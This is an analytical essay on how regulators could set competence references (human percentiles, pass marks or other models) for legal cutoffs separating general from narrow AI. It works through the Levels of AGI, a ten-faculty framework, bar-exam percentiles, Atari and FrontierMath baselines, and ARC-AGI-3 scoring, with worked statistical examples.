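# Scoring AI competence against people, pass marks or other models when setting generality cutoffs

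## What does a generality cutoff need a reference for?

A generality cutoff is a line in a rule, such as a statute or a treaty, that separates general AI systems from narrow ones. A narrow system, such as a chess engine or an image classifier, does one task or a small family of tasks. A general system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, does a great many, including some that its developers never trained it for. Regulators draw this line so that they can place heavier duties on general systems or ban some of them. To draw it, they need to set a bar for competence on each task and count the tasks on which a system reaches the bar. Each bar needs a reference to compare the system's score with, which can be the scores of people, a stated pass mark or the scores of other AI models.

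### Why anyone would restrict generality

The argument for keeping AI narrow starts from predictability. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) points out that a top chess program may make moves no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. With a general system, the range of things it might do is also uncertain. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, but it turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre then warns of much larger dangers, above all that people will lose control of systems they cannot understand, and that a handful of companies will absorb economic and social power through them.

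He wants governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to favour what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control. Generality is only one part of that combination, and his Tool AI can include general-purpose parts that work at about human level. A rule that restricts generality alone is less selective than his proposal, and far more depends on where it draws the line between narrow and general.

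*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a public administration paper that draws its lessons from policing, makes a version of this argument. It recommends that agencies prefer a narrow tool wherever they have the data, methods and expertise to build one, because a bounded task, defined data and measurable outputs give an inspector something definite to check. It also concedes that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the training data do not exist, the task is too novel or the cost is too high. This weakens the case for turning the preference into a ban on general systems, which would rule out those uses.

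*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids measuring competence by limiting the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to define and measure. But computation is an input, and a regulator who cares about the breadth of a system's abilities has to look at what the system can do.

### The bar comes before the count

We can't tell how general a system is from how it was made. Some people call language models narrow because they learn largely by predicting the next word. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes many different abilities. Generality has to be judged by which tasks a system can do.

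*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the Levels of AGI framework, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches "a target performance threshold". Someone therefore has to set that threshold before the tasks can be counted. A regulator who counted attempts instead would find almost every chatbot fully general, because a language model will produce a legal brief, a proof or a Latin poem on request, whether or not the result is any good.

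Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were artificial general intelligence because they could do such a variety of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general enough. Using the median adult with the relevant skill as their reference, they judged the leading models of September 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. The two sides were describing much the same models, and they disagreed largely because only Morris and colleagues had set a performance bar.

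Suppose a law calls a system general once it is competent at ten of twenty listed tasks. A chatbot produces passable-looking answers on all twenty, matches the typical skilled adult on twelve and matches experts on three. It is general if the bar is the typical skilled adult and narrow if the bar is an expert. The European Union's AI Act also combines competence with a range of tasks, defining a general-purpose model as one capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as the origin of the legal concept. The definition puts no figure on "competently".

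A competence bar does not settle what counts as a separate task. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because users can adapt them to a variety of tasks. This disagreement is about how to divide the work into tasks, so agreeing on how well a system must do the work would not resolve it.

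### People, a pass mark or other models

A raw test score can't serve as a generality cutoff without something to compare it to. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, grants that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how capable either system is, because the questions may have been very easy or very hard.

A human-referenced score places the system among the results of a group of people who took the same test, usually as a percentile. Aguirre rightly criticizes loose talk of "human level", since people differ enormously at any given task. A percentile is better because it specifies a point in that range. A criterion-referenced score compares the system with a stated standard of performance, regardless of who else meets it, and the pass mark is the lowest score that counts as competent. A model-referenced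 score compares the system with other AI models, for example by its rank or its distance from the best.

The terms "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" come from educational testing. The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew the distinction in the early 1960s, and *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) traces it to the training of people who had to operate machinery. An instructor needed to know whether a trainee could run the system safely, and class rank didn't show that. Glaser and his co-author David Klaus gave the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. For each grade, one can list the jobs a person must be able to do and then test for those. In 1963 Glaser wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard".

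Human percentiles and model rankings fall on the same side of that division. Both are norm-referenced, although "better than half of skilled adults" sounds more like a standard of quality than "third on the leaderboard" does. The reference group for a human percentile is a set of people, represented by a norm sample, the particular people who sat the test at a particular time. The reference group for a model ranking is whatever models exist on the day, and it normally includes the model under test.

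It matters whether test-takers belong to the reference group. Fulcher and Svalberg observe that norm-referencing in schools puts half the population below average, whereas everyone can in principle meet a criterion. This limit doesn't apply to AI systems scored against people, because no model is in the human sample. All models could exceed the human median at once, or none could. Ranking models against each other is still competitive, as in the classroom, because one model always comes first.

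In practice, a pass mark that looks criterion-referenced can also come from a norm. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes the California High School Proficiency Examination, which decided whether students over 16 could leave school with a certificate. The exam looked criterion-referenced because it had a passing score, but officials had set that score at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Glass called this "pure norm-referencing". The same thing can happen with AI. If the median skilled adult gets 70% on a test and a regulator therefore writes "70%" into a rule, the rule's pass mark is based on human performance.

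Glass also shows that the meaning of "criterion" had changed by then. Glaser meant a description of what a person at a given score can do. Robert Mager's 1962 manual on teaching objectives added a minimum acceptable performance, later writers treated the two as one, and by the mid-1970s many specialists used "criterion" for the cut-off score itself. A rule needs a cut-off, but a mark of 80% that nobody has connected to a description of ability is absolute only in that it doesn't depend on other test-takers' scores.

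### One test, three verdicts

Suppose one task on a regulator's list has a 400-question test. Among adults who have the skill it tests, the median score is 70%, the 90th percentile is 85% and the 99th percentile is 94%. A panel has set the pass mark at 80%. In year 1 there are three AI models, which score 60%, 72% and 82%.

Regulators might call a model competent if it scores at least the skilled-adult median, at least the pass mark, or within 5 percentage points of the best model. The best model scores 82%, so the last bar is 77%.

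| Model | Score | Human rule: 70% or more | Pass-mark rule: 80% or more | Best-model rule: 77% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (240 correct) | Not competent | Not competent | Not competent |
| B | 72% (288 correct) | Competent | Not competent | Not competent |
| C | 82% (328 correct) | Competent | Competent | Competent |

The rules disagree only about Model B, which scores above the typical skilled adult but below the pass mark. Human references are not always lenient, though. If the regulator had chosen the 90th percentile of skilled adults, the bar would have been 85% and no model would have counted as competent.

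The pass-mark rule and the best-model rule agree on every model in year 1, but for unrelated reasons. Model C meets the pass mark because it answered at least 320 questions correctly, and it meets the best-model rule because the best model always does. If the three scores had been 3%, 5% and 12%, the model with 12% would still have counted as competent under the best-model rule. The agreement is a coincidence of the year 1 scores and may not last once better models appear.

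These verdicts are less reliable than they look because they take the scores at face value. If the 400 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400). Model B is 2 points above the human median and Model C is 2 points above the pass mark, so a new set of questions could reverse either result. An average can also hide odd gaps in ability, and changing the reference doesn't fix that. Burden imagines that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could beat the world champion yet lose to an amateur, and asks whether anyone should then call it good at chess.

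### What "fixed" can mean

People who want a cutoff that stays fixed as models improve may have any of three properties in mind.

The weakest is that the number in the rule stays the same. "The median", "80%" and "5 points" can all stay in a statute for decades without amendment, so all three rules have this property and it is no basis for choosing between them.

A stronger property is that the rule always requires the same ability, which a constant number does not guarantee. Glass cites two questions from the Stanford Reading Test that measured the same narrow skill, recognising the letters "ir" in a word. Among second-graders in the norm population, 56% picked out "firm" correctly and 88% picked out "girl". A requirement of eight correct answers in ten would be hard to meet with questions like the first and easy with questions like the second. Similarly, a testing body that replaced the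 400 questions with easier ones would lower the ability needed to reach 80% without changing the text of the rule. Under the best-model rule, the required ability can change even if the questions stay the same, because the bar is at 77% only while the best score is 82%.

The remaining property is that an unchanged model keeps its status. Glass notes that civil service examinations had no passing score, and that examiners ranked the candidates and filled the available jobs from the top. The same exam paper could earn a job in one year and not in another, depending on the other candidates. Model B's status depends on Model C in the same way under the best-model rule. Without Model C in year 1, the best score would be 72%, the best-model bar would drop to 67%, and Model B would be competent with the same 288 correct answers. Under the human rule and the pass-mark rule, Model B's status doesn't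 depend on Model C.

Constant demand and constant status usually go together, but status can stay constant while demand changes. If the ability demanded never changes, an unchanged model keeps its status unless chance changes its result on a retest. But a law could also judge each model only once, on release, so that every model kept its status even as the bar rose for later models.

For a rule meant to cap capability, constant demand and constant status matter far more than a constant number. A rising bar makes an ordinary examination stricter, because passing is a reward, but it makes this kind of rule looser, because competence on enough tasks brings restrictions. A system that was too capable to allow in year 1 becomes allowable later, though nobody has shown that it is any safer. Without constant status, a restricted model could leave the restricted class because a rival company had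 released something stronger, even though its own capabilities had not changed. A moving bar does suit a rule meant to give extra scrutiny to whichever models currently lead the field, since that rule has to follow the leaders to be useful.

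## How do human percentiles define competence?

The best-known scheme for grading AI systems by human percentile is the Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) proposal. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted it in November 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. It rates a system on generality and on performance, meaning how well the system does a task compared with people.

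| Level | Name | Bar on a task | Narrow systems the authors place there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based language program from 1971 |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
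| 4 | Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

The 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" to describe the level better, but kept the threshold at the 99th percentile.

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, the thresholds would be very easy to meet for uncommon skills. Hardly anyone can read Latin, so a program that knew fifty Latin words would score above the 99th percentile of all adults. Morris and colleagues don't specify how much skill a person needs to count as skilled, though, and for a task like drafting contracts, that choice could change the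 threshold a lot.

"Levels of AGI" describes the placements in its table as approximate estimates. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system's images are better than most people can draw. This compares DALL-E 2 with people in general, but the Expert bar is the 90th percentile of people who can draw. The paper adds that DALL-E 2 may only be Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images. A regulator who used these levels would have to specify who operates the system during the test.

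A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them, and may do much better on some. A language model that played chess better than any human would be only an Emerging AGI if it fell below that median on most other tasks. Physical tasks don't count towards the requirement.

### What the proposal leaves open

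Morris and colleagues offer no test of their own, but they say the tasks should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills. They also say some tasks should require a system to recognise the limits of its knowledge and ask for help. They leave open whether any tasks should be compulsory at certain levels.

They also decline to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They variously write "most" tasks, "the majority" and "a very high percentage", which they expect to be below 100% because people's abilities are uneven too and we still call people generally intelligent. On a list of twenty tasks, a majority is at least eleven and 90% is eighteen. The chatbot in the earlier example, which matched the typical skilled adult on twelve of twenty tasks, would be general under a majority cutoff but narrow under a 90% cutoff.

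The paper also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggests that the answer probably depends on the task. For judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it prefers a comparison with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. If people may use AI tools, their scores will rise as the tools improve, and so will a cutoff set at the human median.

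Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, Morris and colleagues want the test to be a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Nothing could prove conclusively that a system has reached the level, but if it passes the great majority of the tasks, including new ones that testers designed to make it fail, Morris and colleagues would treat it as having the required generality, reasoning that any remaining failures are probably too specialised to matter in practice.

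Letting testers add tasks makes it harder for a developer to prepare a system for a known list. But the verdict then depends on how hard the testers looked, and the requirement changes with each task they add. Each new task also needs its own sample of skilled adults to determine the median.

### Ten faculties and one group of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) sets out a procedure for such comparisons. Like the Levels of AGI proposal, it comes from Google DeepMind, and the two papers share three authors. It uses ten cognitive faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, rather than an open-ended list of tasks. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving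 and social cognition combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues present the list as a starting point and a hypothesis about what general ability requires.

The first step is to test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Testers should keep the tasks private, because scores are weak evidence of ability if the system saw the answers in training. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

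Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. This partly settles the question about tools that the earlier proposal left open. But if the system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge measures search instead of memory, for the people as well as the system. Burnell and colleagues think testers will have to settle this test by test.

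The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). This is meant to cover a wide range of human ability while selecting people whose knowledge and skills have had time to develop.

Finally, the testers work out one score per faculty for each person and for the system, and calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. To get the scores, they could simply combine the task results or use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability based on which questions someone answers correctly and how hard those questions are. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

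Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles, using invented data. A system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile at which a system becomes an AGI, but they say that a system that lags behind people on any one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence.

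The new framework uses one reference group for every task, while the 2023 scheme needs a separate group of skilled adults for each. For reading comprehension, the two schemes' groups would be much alike. But the new framework also counts legal and medical knowledge as part of memory, and few people with a high-school education are lawyers or doctors, so the group's median score in those subjects would be far below that of skilled adults. With one group, though, the same sample of people could in principle take every test, which would make the human data much cheaper to collect.

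The breadth requirement also changes, from most tasks to all ten faculties. This is stricter in one way, because a system with a single weak faculty fails the requirement. But it can be more lenient about weaknesses within a faculty. If the memory score is an average over five tasks, a system could score above the human median by doing very well on four of them, even if it did worse than almost everyone on the fifth.

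Most people would fail a requirement to score at or above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were statistically unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be in the upper half on all of them. If they were perfectly correlated, half of all people would be. Mental abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real figure is somewhere in between. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on every faculty matches at least 50% of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But the system may beat different people at memory than at reasoning, so it may beat far fewer than half of them on all ten faculties. Similarly, if a system is exactly at the 99th percentile on all ten, up to 10% of people could still be better than it on at least one faculty.

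### How exact is a percentile?

If 100 people take a test and 71 of them score lower than the system, the system is at the 71st percentile of that sample. (Ties need a convention, such as counting each tied person as half.) A regulator wants to know what share of the whole reference group the system would beat, and a sample of 100 people provides only an estimate of that share.

Suppose the system would really beat a share *p* of the group. Each person drawn at random then has a probability *p* of scoring below it, and the share in a sample of *n* people has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In percentage points, that comes to:

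| People tested | At the 50th percentile | At the 90th percentile | At the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

High percentiles are harder to measure than the median, even though the errors get smaller towards the right of the table. An expert differs from an exceptional performer in how many people are still above them, so the error has to be small relative to that share. At the median, half the group is above the system, and an error of 5 points is a tenth of that. At the 90th percentile, 10% are above it and the error is 3 points, while at the 99th, 1% are above it and the error is also 1 point. Keeping the error to a tenth of the share above the system takes 100 people at the median, about 900 at the 90th percentile and about 9,900 at the 99th.

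A sample of 100 people gives an unreliable verdict at Level 4. Suppose a system passes if at most one person in the sample scores higher. A system whose true rank is the 99th percentile will fail about 26% of the time, because the sample will include two or more people who are better. A system at the 97th percentile, with three times as many people above it as the bar allows, will pass about 19% of the time.

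The median is much more reliable, but its error can still matter. The earlier example assumed that the median skilled adult scores 70% on the test and the 90th percentile 85%. If those figures came from 100 people whose scores were roughly bell-shaped, the median would be uncertain by about 1.5 points. Model B beat the median by 2 points, and its own score was already uncertain by about that much.

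The errors also add up when a system has to reach the median on many faculties. If a system's true standing is the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, and it is compared with 100 people on each, it has about an 87% chance of scoring at or above the median on any one of them. Its chance of doing so on all ten is only about 24% if the errors are independent, though it would be higher if the same people sat all the tests, because the errors would then be correlated. So a system that really is above the human median at everything could easily appear to have a weakness, and by chance escape a rule that restricts general systems.

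Burnell and colleagues insist that testers report the uncertainty of every score. They name three main sources: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI output. They ask for a large sample of people but don't list sampling error among these sources. This omission is serious for a bar at the 99th percentile. It may be reasonable for a bar at the median, since a few hundred people reduce the sampling error to 2 or 3 points and badly chosen tasks could cause a larger error.

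### Why "better than everyone" is not a percentile

Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, a stronger test than the 99th percentile. They set it aside because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They aren't entirely consistent, since they describe the system illustrating the third profile as being at the 99th percentile in the text but as outperforming the sample maximum in the caption.

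A cutoff set at the highest human score in a sample depends on one person. If 3% of the reference group is better than a system, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 people drawn at random will include none of them. A system that beats all 100 may therefore be worse than 3% of the group, which is 30,000 people in a profession of a million. The standard error formula gives zero here because the sample share is 100%, so it implies perfect certainty where the data are least informative. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same 99th percentile, but its highest score also tends to be higher, so a rule based on the maximum would get stricter as the sample grew.

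Level 5 requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, which no random sample can establish. Testing everyone would establish it, and so would finding and testing the best person, which is feasible in a few fields. Chess has ratings and championships, so people know whom Stockfish has to beat. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. Nobody has a comparable list of the best people at giving advice or planning a project. Morris and colleagues also mention tasks that no human can do, but success at those doesn't show how well a system does tasks that people can do.

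A legislator who wanted a level above Exceptional could set it at the 99.9th percentile. This could be measured, but keeping the error to 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the top 0.1%, would require testing about 100,000 people from each reference group.

### What anyone has measured so far

As of late November 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of any real system. When it released the framework, it opened a competition on Kaggle, a platform where outside researchers can build tests and run them on leading models. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They promised results for 1 June.

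*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes building Turn Bench, a set of short strategy games that won a prize in the hackathon's executive-functions track. The games change their goals or rules partway through to test whether a model changes its plan. Zxsimon mentions five human testers, who all found the battle games trivial. With five people, a system's percentile can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, ties aside, and the standard error at the median is about 22 percentage points. Easy games also make percentiles too sensitive to small errors, however many people play. If nearly everyone gets a perfect score, one mistake drops a model from a tie for first place to below almost the whole sample. Zxsimon also doubts that results on Turn Bench carry over to practical work.

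Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) announces one of the four grand prizes, for a metacognition test called GAUGE. GAUGE checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers ran it on eight models, and the announcement mentions no human sample. Without one, the results can only rank the models against each other, not place them on a human scale.

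Google DeepMind launched another test on Kaggle on 24 November (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions that check whether models get simple things right every time. The announcement gives no human percentiles, and the test serves a different purpose from the promised profiles.

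One current model has been compared with the human median on one test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence about how efficiently the model handles this kind of problem. But the test covers a small part of what either Google DeepMind scheme would require, and the people tested were not chosen to represent the skilled adults of one scheme or the high-school graduates of the other.

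After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. It lists Levels of AGI among the frameworks that could supply one, and notes that nobody has tested GPT-6 Astra directly on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

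## Which people, tested when, make up the human reference?

Suppose 5% of adults can program. A model that matches the median programmer beats half of them, and if it also beats everyone who can't program, it beats 97.5% of all adults. "The median programmer" and "the 97.5th percentile of adults" are then the same cutoff. More generally, if a share *s* of adults have a skill, and a model beats a share *q* of them and everyone who lacks the skill, it beats 1 − *s*(1 − *q*) of all adults.

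A law that set the same percentile of all adults as the cutoff for every task would be much harder to satisfy on some tasks than on others. To reach the 99th percentile of adults at programming, a system would have to beat 80% of programmers. For a skill that 90% of adults have, it would have to beat almost 99% of the people who have it.

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill being tested. A regulator who follows them has to recruit those adults directly. A random sample of 1,000 adults, for example, would include only about 50 programmers, and a median based on 50 people has a standard error of about 7 percentile points. The choice of who counts as skilled can change the result by more than this sampling error.

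### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the top-10% figure.

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a chart that would put GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile. The closest match he found was for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. On the latest available chart for a July exam, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

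Roughly 23% of July candidates nationally are repeating the bar exam. To exclude them, Martínez modelled the scores of first-time candidates as a bell curve. Their mean score on the multiple-choice half was 143.8, according to official data. The essays are on the same scale, so he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. No one publishes the spread of first-timers' scores, so he worked it out from the pass rate and passing score in New York. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common passing score, to compare GPT-4 only with people who had qualified.

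| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time July candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row, but its stated mean and the 62nd percentile in the row above imply about 45th.)

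On the Levels of AGI scale, the same answers would make GPT-4 an Expert at the bar exam when compared with February candidates, but just short of Competent when compared with people who passed. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says that first-time candidates seem the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. People who passed are the closest of the four groups to "skilled adults", but they took the exam after a long period of revision. Lawyers who passed twenty years ago might do much worse on it today, despite being better lawyers.

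VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran GPT-4's simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. His last two rows rely on his bell-curve assumptions, but the February and July figures differ by 22 percentile points without them. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but found problems with how the researchers had graded its essays, so the essay column is the least reliable part of the table.

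### A hired tester or the world record

In the 2010s, AI researchers often measured progress on a collection of old Atari video games. They converted each score to a scale on which random play was 0% and a human baseline was 100%. The baseline was usually the score of a games tester hired by DeepMind for a 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues. Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, had a median score of 200%, meaning that on the typical game it beat random play by twice as much as the tester did.

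In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) called claims of superhuman play misleading and described the usual baseline, a tester's score, as a beginner's. They replaced it with human world records, which were available for 58 of the 61 games. With the tester's score set at 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. With the world record set at 100%, Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2%, and the agent beat the record in two games.

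Differences in playing time explain very little of this gap on a typical game. People set the records over several hours of play, whereas researchers usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes. But after Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, letting it play with no effective time limit raised its median only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record.

Neither baseline gives a percentile. The tester was one person, who could have been better or worse than most players of these games. A record holder beat everyone else who submitted a score, but nobody knows how many people seriously tried. A world record is a reasonable reference for the Superhuman level, but for the Competent level a regulator would need the scores of many ordinary players, which neither baseline includes.

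### One person, one team or eight teams

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written to test AI. The research organisation Epoch AI held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025 to find out how well people do on it, according to its *FrontierMath competition*. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams of four or five, had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code but not use generative AI.

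The average team solved 19% of the questions, and individual teams generally solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22%, or five questions. Counting every question that at least one team solved, the teams' combined score was 35%, or eight questions, some of which o4-mini also solved. The model therefore scored above the human baseline if that means the average team's score, but not if it means the combined score.

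Epoch scored teams, not individuals. One person would presumably have done worse than a team, since even the teams lacked experts in some of the fields. The baseline for individuals would then be below 19%, and the model would be further above it.

The pooled score favors the humans because a question counts as solved if any of eight teams gets it right, while o4-mini had one try. If eight teams each had an independent 10% chance of solving a question, the chance that at least one would solve it is 57%. For a fair comparison with the pooled score, the model should get eight tries too. Epoch concluded that the human baseline for the contest was probably between 20% and 30%.

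The baseline for the full benchmark was harder to estimate. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch reweighted the results to match, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled teams' score to 52%. Epoch had doubts about this method because it would also put o4-mini at about 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch has since corrected many FrontierMath questions, so none of these figures apply to the current version.

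A regulator who wants a "human-level" bar for research tasks should choose between individuals and teams according to the risk. If the worry is that a model could replace a single employee, the bar should come from individuals. If the worry is that one person with a model could do what now takes a group of specialists, the regulator needs to know how well such groups do. The time people are given also matters. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while contestants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch thought people might improve substantially with more time.

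### How ARC-AGI-3 uses human scores

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that a superhuman agent should also learn more efficiently than people. ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, measures learning efficiency by counting how many actions a system needs the first time it plays.

Each environment consists of several levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a level that the system completes:

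level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. An uncompleted level scores zero. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level environment the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that never completes the last level can't score more than 67% on that environment, however efficient it was on the earlier levels. The total score is the average over all environments.

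This score is not a percentile, so 60% doesn't mean that a system beats 60% of people. It's also hard to compare with other human-based scores. *VISTA* (2026) reports results on ARC-AGI-3 and on another collection of games, AI GameStore. A system that gets half the median human's points on an AI GameStore game scores 50, while a system that is half as efficient as the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 scores 25. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that action counts reveal differences that success rates hide, but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency.

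ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested in person in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game they played, with no practice, and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. Most games were each played by about ten people.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In the data for the 25 public environments, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, had a similar standard of at least two human solvers per task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems.

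The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. In one public game, only two of twelve players completed the last level, so the baseline comes from the slower of those two, who still did better than ten of the twelve people who tried. On hard levels, then, "the median human" performed well above the median of the people tested.

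### Why the best launch score went from 0.37% to 0.50%

At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid relying on a freak result, as The Decoder explained at the time. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

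One reason was luck. In at least one level, players who made an early choice they couldn't have known was wrong could no longer achieve the lowest possible action count. With the second-best player as the baseline, one such choice could dominate a score. The other reason was that efficiency beyond the baseline earned no extra credit, so a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100%.

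A slower human baseline makes every AI system look better. Suppose that on one level the second-best person took 10 actions, the median person took 14 and a model took 20. Changing the baseline from the second-best person to the median would raise the model's score for that level from (10/20)², or 25%, to (14/20)², or 49%, for the same 20 actions.

At launch, the best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version of ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score from the same release is 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both scores are close to zero, but the difference shows that a human reference can change without anyone testing new people. A legal cutoff has to specify which people to test and how to turn their results into a threshold.

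### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same semi-private set of environments. The harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and sends its moves back.

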